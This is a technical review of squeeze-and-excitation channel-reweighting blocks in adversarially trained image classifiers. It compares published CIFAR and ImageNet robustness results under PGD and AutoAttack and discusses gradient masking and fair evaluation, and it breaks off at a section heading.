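# Squeeze-and-excitation and channel reweighting in adversarially trained convolutional networks

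## Channel reweighting, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a two-dimensional map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. A layer may output a few dozen channels or a couple of thousand, and in a plain network the next layer receives them unchanged. Many newer designs insert a small module that computes a weight for each channel, separately for every image, and multiplies the channel by that weight.

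Convolutional image classifiers are easily fooled by adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the network assigns them to the wrong class. The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the network trains on such images. Channel reweighting might also help, because a perturbation reaches the output through the channels, and a module that gave low weights to the channels carrying it could weaken it. Published results conflict, and the experiments differ in the sizes of the networks they compare and the strength of the attacks they use, either of which could produce an apparent gain.

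### The squeeze-and-excitation block

A layer outputs C channels, each with H × W positions. The channel-wise activation of a channel is the average magnitude of its values over all positions. It measures how strongly the channel responds to the image, regardless of where the response occurs. The claim that attacks make this average too high in certain channels motivates Channel-wise Activation Suppressing.

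The best-known reweighting module is the squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced. It begins with the squeeze, or global average pooling: the block averages each channel over its positions, which gives a vector z of C numbers. (After a ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, these averages equal the channel-wise activations. Elsewhere they can differ, because z keeps the signs.) The excitation step then passes z through two small fully connected layers:

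s = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · z))

The matrix W₁ compresses the C averages to C/r numbers, where r is the reduction ratio, and W₂ expands them back to C. The sigmoid maps each result to a weight s_c between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies every value in channel c by s_c. The block can therefore shrink a channel's values, but it cannot enlarge them or remove the channel entirely.

For example, a block with two channels of four positions each and r = 2 has a single hidden unit. If the first channel holds the values 1, 3, 2, 2 and the second 0, 4, 8, 4, then averaging each channel gives z = (2, 4). With W₁ = (1, −0.25) and W₂ = (2, −1), W₁z = 2 − 1 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Multiplying by W₂ gives (2, −1), and the sigmoid turns this into s = (0.88, 0.27). The block scales the first channel to 0.88, 2.64, 1.76, 1.76 and the second to 0, 1.08, 2.15, 1.08. The second channel's mean,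 initially twice the first's, is now the smaller of the two.

If an attacker raises the second channel's average from 4 to 8 and leaves the first unchanged, W₁z falls to 0 and both weights become 0.5. The second channel's average after the block rises from 1.08 to 4, so doubling the input nearly quadruples the output. These matrices are invented, and training could just as well produce a block that lowers a channel's weight when its average rises. But the weights depend on the same perturbed image as everything else in the network, so the design alone does not determine whether the block helps or hurts under attack.

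The cost is easy to derive. W₁ has C/r rows and C columns, hence C²/r entries, and W₂ has the same number. Ignoring biases, one block adds

2C²/r parameters.

With C = 256 channels, an SE block has 8,192 parameters at a reduction ratio of r = 16 and 32,768 at r = 4. A 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels has 9 × 256² = 589,824, so the block's parameter count is 1.4% of that layer's at r = 16 and 5.6% at r = 4. An extra skip connection around the block, as in the residual SE variant for adversarial training, adds no parameters.

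A block's parameter count grows with C², so its position strongly affects how many parameters it adds. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has about 25 million parameters, and its last group of layers outputs 2,048 channels. Hu and colleagues attached their blocks to these wide outputs and, at r = 16, added about 2.5 million parameters, or about 10%. More than half of these came from the last group. Computation rose by only 0.26%, because each block's two small layers run once per image, while a convolution runs at every position.

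The SE block was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and all the figures here were measured without an attack. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the block cut ResNet-50's error from 24.80% to 23.29%, close to the 23.17% of a plain network with twice the depth and about twice the computation. It also cut the error of a 110-layer ResNet from 6.37% to 5.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.88% to 23.85% on CIFAR-100, two sets of 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes. The choice of r made little difference to accuracy on ordinary images. In a separate series of ImageNet runs, every value tested from 2 to 16 gave an error between 22.25% and 22.29%, while r = 32 gave 22.72% and the plain network 23.30%. The winning entry in the 2017 ImageNet classification competition was also based on a network built from SE blocks.

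### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is) and S is the set of allowed perturbations δ. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights so that even this worst case has a low loss. In practice, attacks solve the inner part only approximately, and how well they do so matters a great deal in both training and testing.

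The usual set S limits the maximum norm of δ, the largest change to any single colour value. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker on CIFAR may change each one by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack within a named budget, and the figure means little unless both are given.

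TRADES and MART are two of the three variants of adversarial training that recur in experiments on channel modules. TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any change in the network's output when the image changes within the budget. With more than two classes, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, as in the formula in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Zou, Wang and colleagues observe in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that an adversarial example is properly defined only for an image that the network already classifies correctly. MART therefore puts more of its penalty on images for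 which the network gives the right class a low probability.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Their method, Fast-AT, approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step from a random starting point. With some further shortcuts, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes and an ImageNet network to 43% (at the small budget of 2/255) in 12 hours. ImageNet studies that must train dozens of networks tend to use Fast-AT because of this speed.

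### PGD, AutoAttack and gradient masking

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every colour value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to stay within the budget. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step the size of the whole budget. More steps usually make the attack stronger. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

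PGD gives only an upper bound on robustness, because an adversarial example may exist within the budget even when PGD fails to find one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many such failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which can leave the search stuck well below the highest loss however many steps it takes. The other is the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1, until the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's raw output scores by 100 changes neither its decisions nor its robustness, but it pushes the probabilities to the extremes and can leave PGD without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original scores, the gradient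 vanished in almost every coordinate and PGD had almost no effect, but the attack worked once they divided the scores by a constant.

Gradient masking is the general term for a network looking robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist. This risk applies to channel modules because multiplying channels by weights can change the scale of the output scores, and it multiplies the gradient along each channel by the same weight as the activation.

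Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step size and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). DLR divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

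Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 networks from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for 8. The table gives their results for three CIFAR-10 networks, all at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The first is a plain adversarially trained network, the second is a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, and the third uses k-winners-take-all, a method of selecting activations.

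| Robust accuracy, % | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.14 | 80.89 | 79.28 |
| As first published | 47.04 | 55.0 | 52.4 |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 57.07 | 39.99 |
| Adaptive PGD, DLR | 44.28 | 43.50 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 44.06 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 49.73 | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 43.48 | 18.50 |

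In the published figures, the defence by Pang and colleagues beats plain adversarial training by 8 points, but under AutoAttack it is half a point behind. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, which improves only the step size, would still have put it 12 points ahead, so it took a change of loss to expose the problem. A gain under PGD can vanish under AutoAttack in this way because both networks have about the same number of adversarial examples, but PGD finds fewer of them in one than in the other.

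### Two defences that selected activations

Channel modules have precursors that modified single activations, and two of these failed. Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning in 2018. At each layer the network samples activations at random, favouring larger ones, sets the unsampled ones to zero, and scales up the rest to compensate. The idea was that an attacker could not exploit activations that might be absent on the next run. A single gradient is unreliable because it is computed on one random version of the network and the next prediction uses another, but an attacker can average the gradients from many runs on the same image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence this way later the same year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Croce and Hein also averaged gradients when attacking random defences, using 20 per step. They measured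 lower robust accuracy than the original papers had in all nine cases they tried, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

The k-winners-take-all method, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, involves no randomness. It replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. In the last column of the table, FAB, which relies on gradients, did not fool the network on a single image. Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%, about half of what remained after the cross-entropy attack. On the plain adversarially trained network, Square Attack is the weakest of the four, as expected given that it uses less information. A black-box attack that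 beats white-box ones is thus a good warning sign of gradient masking. The published accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50%, far below that of the plain network.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, cite the failure of k-winners-take-all as a reason to avoid any top-k step in their own channel module and to use a differentiable mask. An SE block is safer than either forerunner in this respect because it has no random step and no hard cut-off. However, its sigmoid can still produce weights close to zero, which leave a gradient attack with little signal through those channels. Testing with attacks that do not depend on that signal can show whether this matters.

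### What a fair test of a channel module needs

The compared networks should have about the same capacity, because a module that adds parameters may raise robust accuracy merely by making the network bigger. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstand attacks better, and that very small ones trained against PGD can end up predicting one fixed class for every image. The number of parameters a module adds varies widely. On ResNet-18, which has 11.17 million parameters, Gonçalves and colleagues count 0.27 million extra for their own module and 10.71 million for another, FTA2C. For the SE block, the number depends on placement. With the placement that Hu and colleagues chose, adding blocks with r = 4 takes ResNet-50 from 25.6 to 35.7 million parameters. Peng and colleagues put blocks with the same r after the narrower 3×3 convolutions, and their network grew from 25.9 to 26.2 million.

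The natural control is a plain network made slightly wider or deeper until it matches the one with the module. Ideally it should match in computation as well as parameters, since SE blocks added 10% more parameters but only 0.26% more computation. Because the number of added parameters depends on r, comparing values of r also means comparing networks of different sizes, unless the experimenters compensate elsewhere.

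Both networks also need the same training recipe. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues reached 46.06% robust accuracy with single-step training and 50.69% with PGD training, a gap of 4.6 points with the same architecture and the same set of shortcuts. Single-step training can also fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. When Wong and colleagues raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 46.06% to zero, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 80%. Single-step training also trails PGD training at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% for single-step training and 30.65% for PGD training. Results from one recipe may not carry over to another, because a module that helps by stabilizing single-step training could do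 nothing under full PGD training.

Robust accuracy also varies between trainings of the same network from different random seeds. Peng and colleagues trained each of their main ImageNet configurations three times and evaluated each trained network three times. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, the standard deviations were between 0.10 and 0.31 points. The true spread may be somewhat larger, because each configuration's nine values come from only three independent trainings. If two networks each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between single runs of them has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a gain of half a point from one run of each is weak evidence.

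Finally, the attack has to be strong. AutoAttack is the usual standard, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, present it as a minimum test because its settings are fixed and it does not adapt to individual defences. RobustBench allows for this by listing the best known attack result for each network next to the AutoAttack figure, and it covers more than 120 networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For a module with unusual internals, an attack written for that module is better still.

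Few studies of channel modules meet all of these requirements. Peng and colleagues come close. They used the same recipe for every architecture they compared, kept parameter counts near 26 million and repeated the training runs. But to save time, they tested individual components, including the SE block, with ten-step PGD, and ran AutoAttack only on networks that combined all their changes.

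## Squeeze-and-excitation on CIFAR: two studies that disagree

Two studies added SE blocks to residual networks, trained them adversarially on CIFAR-10 and came to opposite conclusions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the ordinary block lowered robust accuracy by about 0.6 points, while a modified version, residual SE, raised it. Peng and colleagues found that the ordinary block raised robust accuracy by up to 0.76 points under AutoAttack, and they consider the modification unnecessary. They suggest that the reduction ratio r explains the disagreement, but the two studies disagree even at r = 16, which both tested with the ordinary block.

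### Four places for an ordinary block

A residual network is a chain of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. A branch of convolutions turns the input x into the correction u, a skip connection carries x past the branch unchanged, and the block outputs x + u. An SE module can go in several places in this arrangement, and Huang and colleagues tried four of them:

- Standard SE sits at the end of the branch, just before the addition.
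- Pre-SE sits at the start of the branch.
- Identity-SE sits on the skip connection.
- Conv3×3-SE sits inside the branch, directly after the 3×3 convolution, as in the compact network MobileNetV3.

Hu and colleagues had already tried the first three when they introduced the SE block, on ordinary images.

The base network is large, with 33 residual blocks and 265 million parameters. Each block uses a bottleneck design, in which a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 3×3 convolution, and another 1×1 convolution increases it again afterward. Huang and colleagues trained with TRADES, their default loss, for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255. They attacked with PGD-20 and CW-40, a 40-step attack that uses a loss from Carlini and Wagner. That loss compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes, which avoids the vanishing gradient that can make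 cross-entropy attacks fail. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with the change from the plain network in brackets.

| Design | r | Parameters, millions | Clean, % | PGD-20, % | CW-40, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | – | 265 | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 |
| Standard SE | 16 | 296 | 84.56 | 56.87 (−0.62) | 54.52 (−0.55) |
| Conv3×3-SE | 16 | 273 | 85.26 | 57.10 (−0.39) | 54.77 (−0.30) |
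| Identity-SE | 16 | 293 | 85.20 | 57.04 (−0.45) | 54.94 (−0.13) |
| Pre-SE | 16 | 293 | 85.81 | 57.31 (−0.18) | 55.32 (+0.25) |
| Residual SE | 16 | 296 | 85.75 | 57.86 (+0.37) | 55.95 (+0.88) |
| Residual SE | 32 | 281 | 85.22 | 57.98 (+0.49) | 55.54 (+0.47) |
| Residual SE | 64 | 273 | 85.61 | 57.77 (+0.28) | 56.05 (+0.98) |

(Huang and colleagues print −0.40 for Conv3×3-SE under CW-40, but their accuracies differ by 0.30.)

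Standard SE lowered all three accuracies even though it made the network 12% larger, so a shortage of capacity cannot be the reason. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Huang and colleagues averaged each result over several trainings, and for the plain network they report standard deviations of 0.21 points under PGD-20 and 0.10 under CW-40. If every row averages three trainings, as in their comparison of finished networks, and the standard deviation is about 0.2 points throughout, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 0.16 points. Standard SE lowered each accuracy by more than three times that amount.

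The other placements give weaker evidence. Conv3×3-SE's losses are about two standard errors. Identity-SE's loss is clear under PGD-20 but not under CW-40, and Pre-SE's two changes have opposite signs and could both be noise. Huang and colleagues claim that SE and all the variants of Hu and colleagues degrade robustness, which is more than these results show. They left Pre-SE out of the table in the published main text, and its gain under CW-40 appears only in the supplement.

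### Residual SE and the suppression hypothesis

Huang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary block may hurt by "excessively suppressing or amplifying channels". Their remedy is a second skip connection, which runs around the SE module alone. If u is the output of the branch and s is the vector of SE weights, the two designs compute:

ordinary SE: x + s·u

residual SE: x + u + s·u = x + (1 + s)·u

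Ordinary SE thus multiplies each channel of u by a factor between 0 and 1, and residual SE by a factor between 1 and 2.

Taken literally, half of the hypothesis is wrong, because an ordinary SE block cannot amplify a channel, while residual SE, the version that works, amplifies every channel. The hypothesis makes more sense if it is about the channels' relative sizes. A factor common to all channels matters little, because the last convolution in the branch can learn to produce larger or smaller values to compensate. Unequal factors that change from image to image are harder to undo. With ordinary SE, one channel's multiplier can be a hundred times another's, but with residual SE it is always less than twice another's.

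The invented two-channel block from the previous section illustrates the difference. Its channels have means of 2 and 4, and its weights are 0.88 and 0.27. When an attacker raises the second mean to 8, both weights become 0.5. With no SE module, the ratio of the second mean to the first doubles from 2 to 4. With ordinary SE, it rises from 0.61 to 4, a factor of 6.6, because the attack also changes the weights. With residual SE, it rises from 1.35 to 4, a factor of 3. The extra skip thus limits, but does not eliminate, what an attacker gains by changing the weights. If the weights moved the other way, the skip would also limit the protection they gave.

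An SE network can represent everything the plain network can. If W₂ is zero, every channel weight is 0.5, and doubling the branch's output reproduces the plain network exactly. Any harm from SE must therefore come from the solution that training finds. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' description of the extra skip as a form of regularization during adversarial training.

Their experiments don't test the hypothesis directly, because they report no measurements of the weights, such as how many were close to zero in the Standard SE network or whether attacks changed them. The Identity-SE result also fits the hypothesis poorly. Identity-SE acts on the path that carries the signal from block to block, so it can suppress channels more severely than Standard SE. A weight of 0.9 at each of the 11 blocks in a stage would leave 31% of a channel's original value on that path, and no other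 connection would bypass the reduction. Yet Identity-SE lost less than Standard SE under both attacks. Training may have kept its weights near 1, but confirming this would require measuring them.

Two variants outside the ablation's five designs could separate the possible causes. A multiplier of (1 + s)/2 lies between 0.5 and 1, so it limits the ratio between channels exactly as residual SE does but never amplifies a channel. A multiplier of 2s lies between 0 and 2, so it allows amplification without limiting the ratio. If the first matched residual SE and the second did not, relative suppression would be the likely cause.

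### How much residual SE adds

Huang and colleagues also tested residual SE as the last of several changes to the block. They first replaced basic blocks (two 3×3 convolutions each) with bottleneck blocks. They then split the 3×3 convolution into parallel groups, arranged the pieces hierarchically so that some receive the output of others, and finally added residual SE at r = 64. Adding residual SE increased the network's parameter count from 262 to 270 million.

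| Dataset and attack | Without SE, % | With residual SE, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 86.29 ± 0.07 | 86.55 ± 0.10 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 59.48 ± 0.12 | 60.48 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, CW-40 | 56.94 ± 0.27 | 57.78 ± 0.09 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 59.32 ± 0.13 | 60.22 ± 0.57 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 33.46 ± 0.22 | 33.88 ± 0.03 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, CW-40 | 29.65 ± 0.14 | 29.91 ± 0.15 | 0.26 |

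The gains on CIFAR-10 are large relative to the reported spread, although a standard deviation of 0.00 is surprisingly small for separate training runs and may understate the noise. On CIFAR-100, the gain under CW-40 is only about two standard errors if each figure averages three runs. The hierarchical convolutions added 1.98 points under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, twice as much as residual SE.

The extra 8 million parameters account for very little of this. In the same study, a plain wide residual network with 267 million parameters was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than one with 128 million, by 0.41 points under PGD-20 and 0.33 under CW-40. If doubling the network adds about 0.4 points, enlarging it by 3% should add a few hundredths of a point.

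The evidence on gradient masking is less direct, because Huang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their finished networks but not on the SE ablation. The four finished networks, called RobustResNets, all contain residual SE. When trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 1.3 to 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW-40. For the four plain wide residual networks of similar computation, the drop was 1.5 to 1.7 points. If gradient masking from residual SE had made CW-40 much less effective, the drop should have been larger for the RobustResNets. So the gain under CW-40 is probably real, but these figures don't show how large it would be under AutoAttack.

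The choice of r had no clear effect on residual SE. In the first table, CW-40 accuracy was 55.95% at r = 16, 55.54% at r = 32 and 56.05% at r = 64, and the three values ranked in a different order under PGD-20. Huang and colleagues used r = 64 in their finished networks. At that value, the module adds a quarter as many parameters as at r = 16.

### The sweep of r by Peng and colleagues

Peng and colleagues varied r for ordinary SE on WRN-22-10, a wide residual network with 22 layers and about 27 million parameters. It has nine basic blocks, three each with 160, 320 and 640 channels. The sweep appears to have used the loss from standard adversarial training, the original method of Mądry and colleagues, instead of TRADES, because the plain network's accuracies match those Peng and colleagues list elsewhere for standard adversarial training. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

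Peng and colleagues don't give the number of parameters added at each r, but it follows from the cost formula of 2C²/r per SE module. With one module in each residual block, the total is

2 × 3 × (160² + 320² + 640²) / r = 3,225,600 / r.

This comes to 1.61 million parameters at r = 2 (6% of the network) and 0.05 million at r = 64 (0.2%). The numbers double if they put a module after each of the two convolutions in a block, and their description doesn't make clear whether they did.

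| r | Parameters added, millions | Clean, % | PGD-20, % | AutoAttack, % | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | – | 83.82 | 52.64 | 48.38 | – |
| 2 | 1.61 | 86.95 | 53.48 | 49.14 | +0.76 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 86.75 | 53.52 | 49.13 | +0.75 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 86.48 | 53.39 | 49.11 | +0.73 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 84.97 | 53.04 | 48.89 | +0.51 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 83.61 | 52.24 | 48.20 | −0.18 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 82.90 | 51.43 | 47.44 | −0.94 |

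Peng and colleagues give no standard deviations here, and the figures may come from single training runs. The trend is still hard to dismiss, because AutoAttack accuracy falls at every step from r = 2 to r = 64, and six numbers in random order would do that only once in 720 times. But accuracy barely changes up to r = 8 and falls steeply only beyond r = 16, so "smaller is better" overstates the trend. The gain over the plain network is less certain than the trend, because all six comparisons use the same baseline figure. If that figure were 0.3 points too low, the gain at r = 16 would shrink from 0.51 to about 0.2 points.

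Network size alone is unlikely to account for the gain. Under the same loss, Peng and colleagues' plain WRN-28-10, with 37 million parameters, reached 48.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 0.07 points above WRN-22-10. Adding an SE module at r = 8 to each block raised accuracy ten times as much as moving from WRN-22-10 to WRN-28-10, and added a twenty-fifth as many parameters, or less than a tenth if each block had two modules.

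In the sweep, clean accuracy also rose by 3.13 points at r = 2, compared with 0.76 points for accuracy under AutoAttack. Part of the robust gain could therefore come from the network classifying more images correctly before the attack. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, 57.7% stayed correct under AutoAttack in the plain network and 56.5% did at r = 2. Ordinary SE therefore improved clean accuracy, but correctly classified images were, if anything, slightly easier to attack than in the plain network. Residual SE did better by this measure in the ablation of Huang and colleagues, where the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under CW-40 rose from 64.4% to 65.5% at r = 64.

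### Why r does not settle the disagreement

Peng and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues saw harm because they tested only r = 16. Huang and colleagues did test the ordinary block only at a nominal r = 16, but Peng and colleagues' own network gained 0.51 points under AutoAttack at that setting and lost accuracy only at r = 32 and above. The choice of attack doesn't explain the disagreement either, because both studies report PGD-20. At r = 16, ordinary SE changed PGD-20 accuracy by −0.62 points in Huang and colleagues' study and +0.40 points in Peng and colleagues' study.

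Noise could account for a good part of that gap of about one point. If separate training runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, and if Huang and colleagues averaged three runs where Peng and colleagues used one, the gap is between two and three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

The same r also gives different numbers of hidden units in the two networks. A module computes its C weights from C/r hidden units. In Peng and colleagues' WRN-22-10 at r = 64, the first stage has 160/64 = 2.5 hidden units, so two or three numbers determine 160 weights. Huang and colleagues' network is far wider, and its parameter counts imply 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 channels at the block outputs in the three stages, which gives 64, 128 and 256 hidden units at r = 16. WRN-22-10 has 80, 160 and 320 at r = 2, and half as many at r = 4. If narrow hidden layers were what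 hurt SE networks, the Standard SE network should have done about as well as the best settings in the sweep, but it lost accuracy.

The Conv3×3-SE row is even harder to reconcile with their explanation. The 3×3 convolutions in this network's bottleneck blocks have 256 to 1,024 channels, a quarter as many as the block outputs. SE modules at r = 16 there would add about 1.9 million parameters, but Huang and colleagues report an increase of 8 million, which matches r = 4. They probably set the hidden width from the block's output channels and kept it for the narrower position, though this is an inference from the parameter count. If so, they tested almost exactly what Peng and colleagues recommend, an SE module at r = 4 directly after the 3×3 convolution, and robust accuracy fell by 0.39 points under PGD-20 and 0.30 under CW-40.

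Peng and colleagues also conclude from their sweep that residual SE is unnecessary, but they didn't include it in the sweep. The two designs differ most when r is large. At r = 64, ordinary SE lost 1.21 points under PGD-20 in their network, while residual SE gained 0.28 in Huang and colleagues' network. Perhaps the extra skip protects a network from weights based on too little information, because it keeps every channel from falling below its original size. Testing this would require training both designs at r = 64 in the same network.

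### The remaining differences

The training loss is the most promising explanation for the disagreement. Without SE, WRN-22-10 reached 48.38% accuracy under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training and 51.06% with TRADES. That gain of 2.68 points is more than three times the best gain from SE. SE may help a weaker training method by correcting faults that TRADES already corrects.

Comparisons of complete architectures give this idea some support. Peng and colleagues applied four changes together: SE at r = 4, a smoother activation function, a different first stage and a new distribution of depth and width. On WRN-22-10, these changes raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.92 points with standard adversarial training but only 0.65 with TRADES. On WRN-28-10, the gains were 3.51 and 0.31. The RobustResNets show a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where their advantage over plain networks of similar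 computation under PGD-20 was 4.9 to 5.5 points with standard adversarial training and 2.8 to 3.7 with TRADES.

ResNet-50 is an exception, since Peng and colleagues' package gained slightly more there with TRADES (1.32 points) than with standard adversarial training (0.97). None of these comparisons isolates SE. When the whole package gains only 0.31 points, SE's share could well be zero or negative, but it could also be positive if another component did harm.

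Other training settings can reverse a result too. Huang and colleagues credit *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) with observing that the effect of an activation function may depend on weight decay, the penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In their own experiments, smooth activation functions did not beat ReLU in most cases under the 100-epoch recipe, but the smooth function SiLU beat ReLU under a 400-epoch recipe that averages the weights over training. SE modules could be equally sensitive to training settings, but each of the two studies tested SE with only one recipe, so their results would not show it.

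*Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compares plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with versions that add an attention module, a regularization term on the features, or both. The attention module raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and clean accuracy by a similar amount. Peng and colleagues also found gains in both. But the module was not an SE block, and the attacks were PGD and CW, two years before AutoAttack existed, so the result is weak evidence about which of the two SE studies is right.

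Block type and placement are harder to separate. Huang and colleagues tested ordinary SE only in bottleneck blocks, where the end of the branch is four times as wide as the 3×3 convolution. WRN-22-10 has basic blocks, whose branch ends with a 3×3 convolution, so a module after that convolution is also in the Standard SE position. Placement alone therefore explains the disagreement poorly, particularly as SE lowered accuracy in both positions in the bottleneck network. Block type might still matter. Huang and colleagues found that residual SE helped both types across a range of network sizes, but they report no such comparison for ordinary SE.

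Huang and colleagues' network is also much larger and deeper than WRN-22-10, with about ten times as many parameters and 33 residual blocks instead of nine. Each SE module computes its weights from channels that earlier modules have already reweighted, so a shift that an attack causes in the early weights can build up over more modules in the deeper network. That would fit the harm Huang and colleagues saw, although neither study varied depth in networks with ordinary SE.

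The easiest way to narrow down the cause of the disagreement would be to train WRN-22-10 with and without ordinary SE (r = 16), under both standard adversarial training and TRADES, with several seeds each. If the gain disappeared under TRADES, the choice of training loss would explain much of the disagreement. If it persisted, the next step would be to compare basic and bottleneck networks of equal depth and size, using the same SE module in both.

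## Squeeze-and-excitation on ImageNet: gains under PGD, a loss under AutoAttack

SE blocks raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one study and lowered it in another. Peng and colleagues reported a gain of 2.05 points under PGD-10. The March 2025 paper on EasyRobust, an open-source library for training and testing robust vision models, reported a loss of 1.34 points under AutoAttack and a similar loss for ResNet-101. Differences in block design and training recipe are more likely to explain the disagreement than the weaker attack used to measure the gain, because the published figures are evidence against that explanation.

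### SE as the only change to ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues started from a plain ResNet-50 and changed one component at a time. They trained each version with Fast-AT and attacked it with PGD-10 on the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. The SE version has an SE block with r = 4 after the 3×3 convolution in each residual block.

| Test | Plain ResNet-50, % | With SE, % | Gain, points |
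|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.05 | 57.83 | 1.78 |
| PGD-10, 2/255 | 42.81 | 45.09 | 2.28 |
| PGD-10, 4/255 | 30.59 | 32.64 | 2.05 |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 12.62 | 14.01 | 1.39 |

Only part of this gain comes from classifying more images correctly before the attack. At 4/255, the plain network still classified 54.6% of its originally correct images correctly, compared with 56.4% for the SE network. In the same team's CIFAR-10 sweep of r, adding SE slightly lowered this share, so the ImageNet result is better in this respect as well as in size.

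The figures for the plain network average three trainings, but the SE row may come from only one. An earlier paper, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, January 2023), also reported an SE test on ResNet-50, with the same placement and the same r. Its four accuracies for the SE network match those in the table to the last digit, so both papers almost certainly describe the same trained network, and the second result is not a replication.

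*RobArch* also includes four more versions of the block, each replacing the ReLU between the block's two small layers with another activation function. At 4/255, the five SE networks reached between 32.19% and 33.63%, while the plain network in that paper reached 30.43%. All five also beat it on clean images and at the other two budgets, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain.

Replacing ReLU with the smooth function SiLU throughout the network was more effective than adding SE. It raised accuracy at 4/255 by 3.48 points and added no parameters. Widening the first convolution from 64 to 96 channels raised accuracy by 1.47 points and added about 0.01 million parameters. SE added far more parameters than either change, so its gain may come partly from extra capacity.

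### Larger blocks than r = 4 suggests

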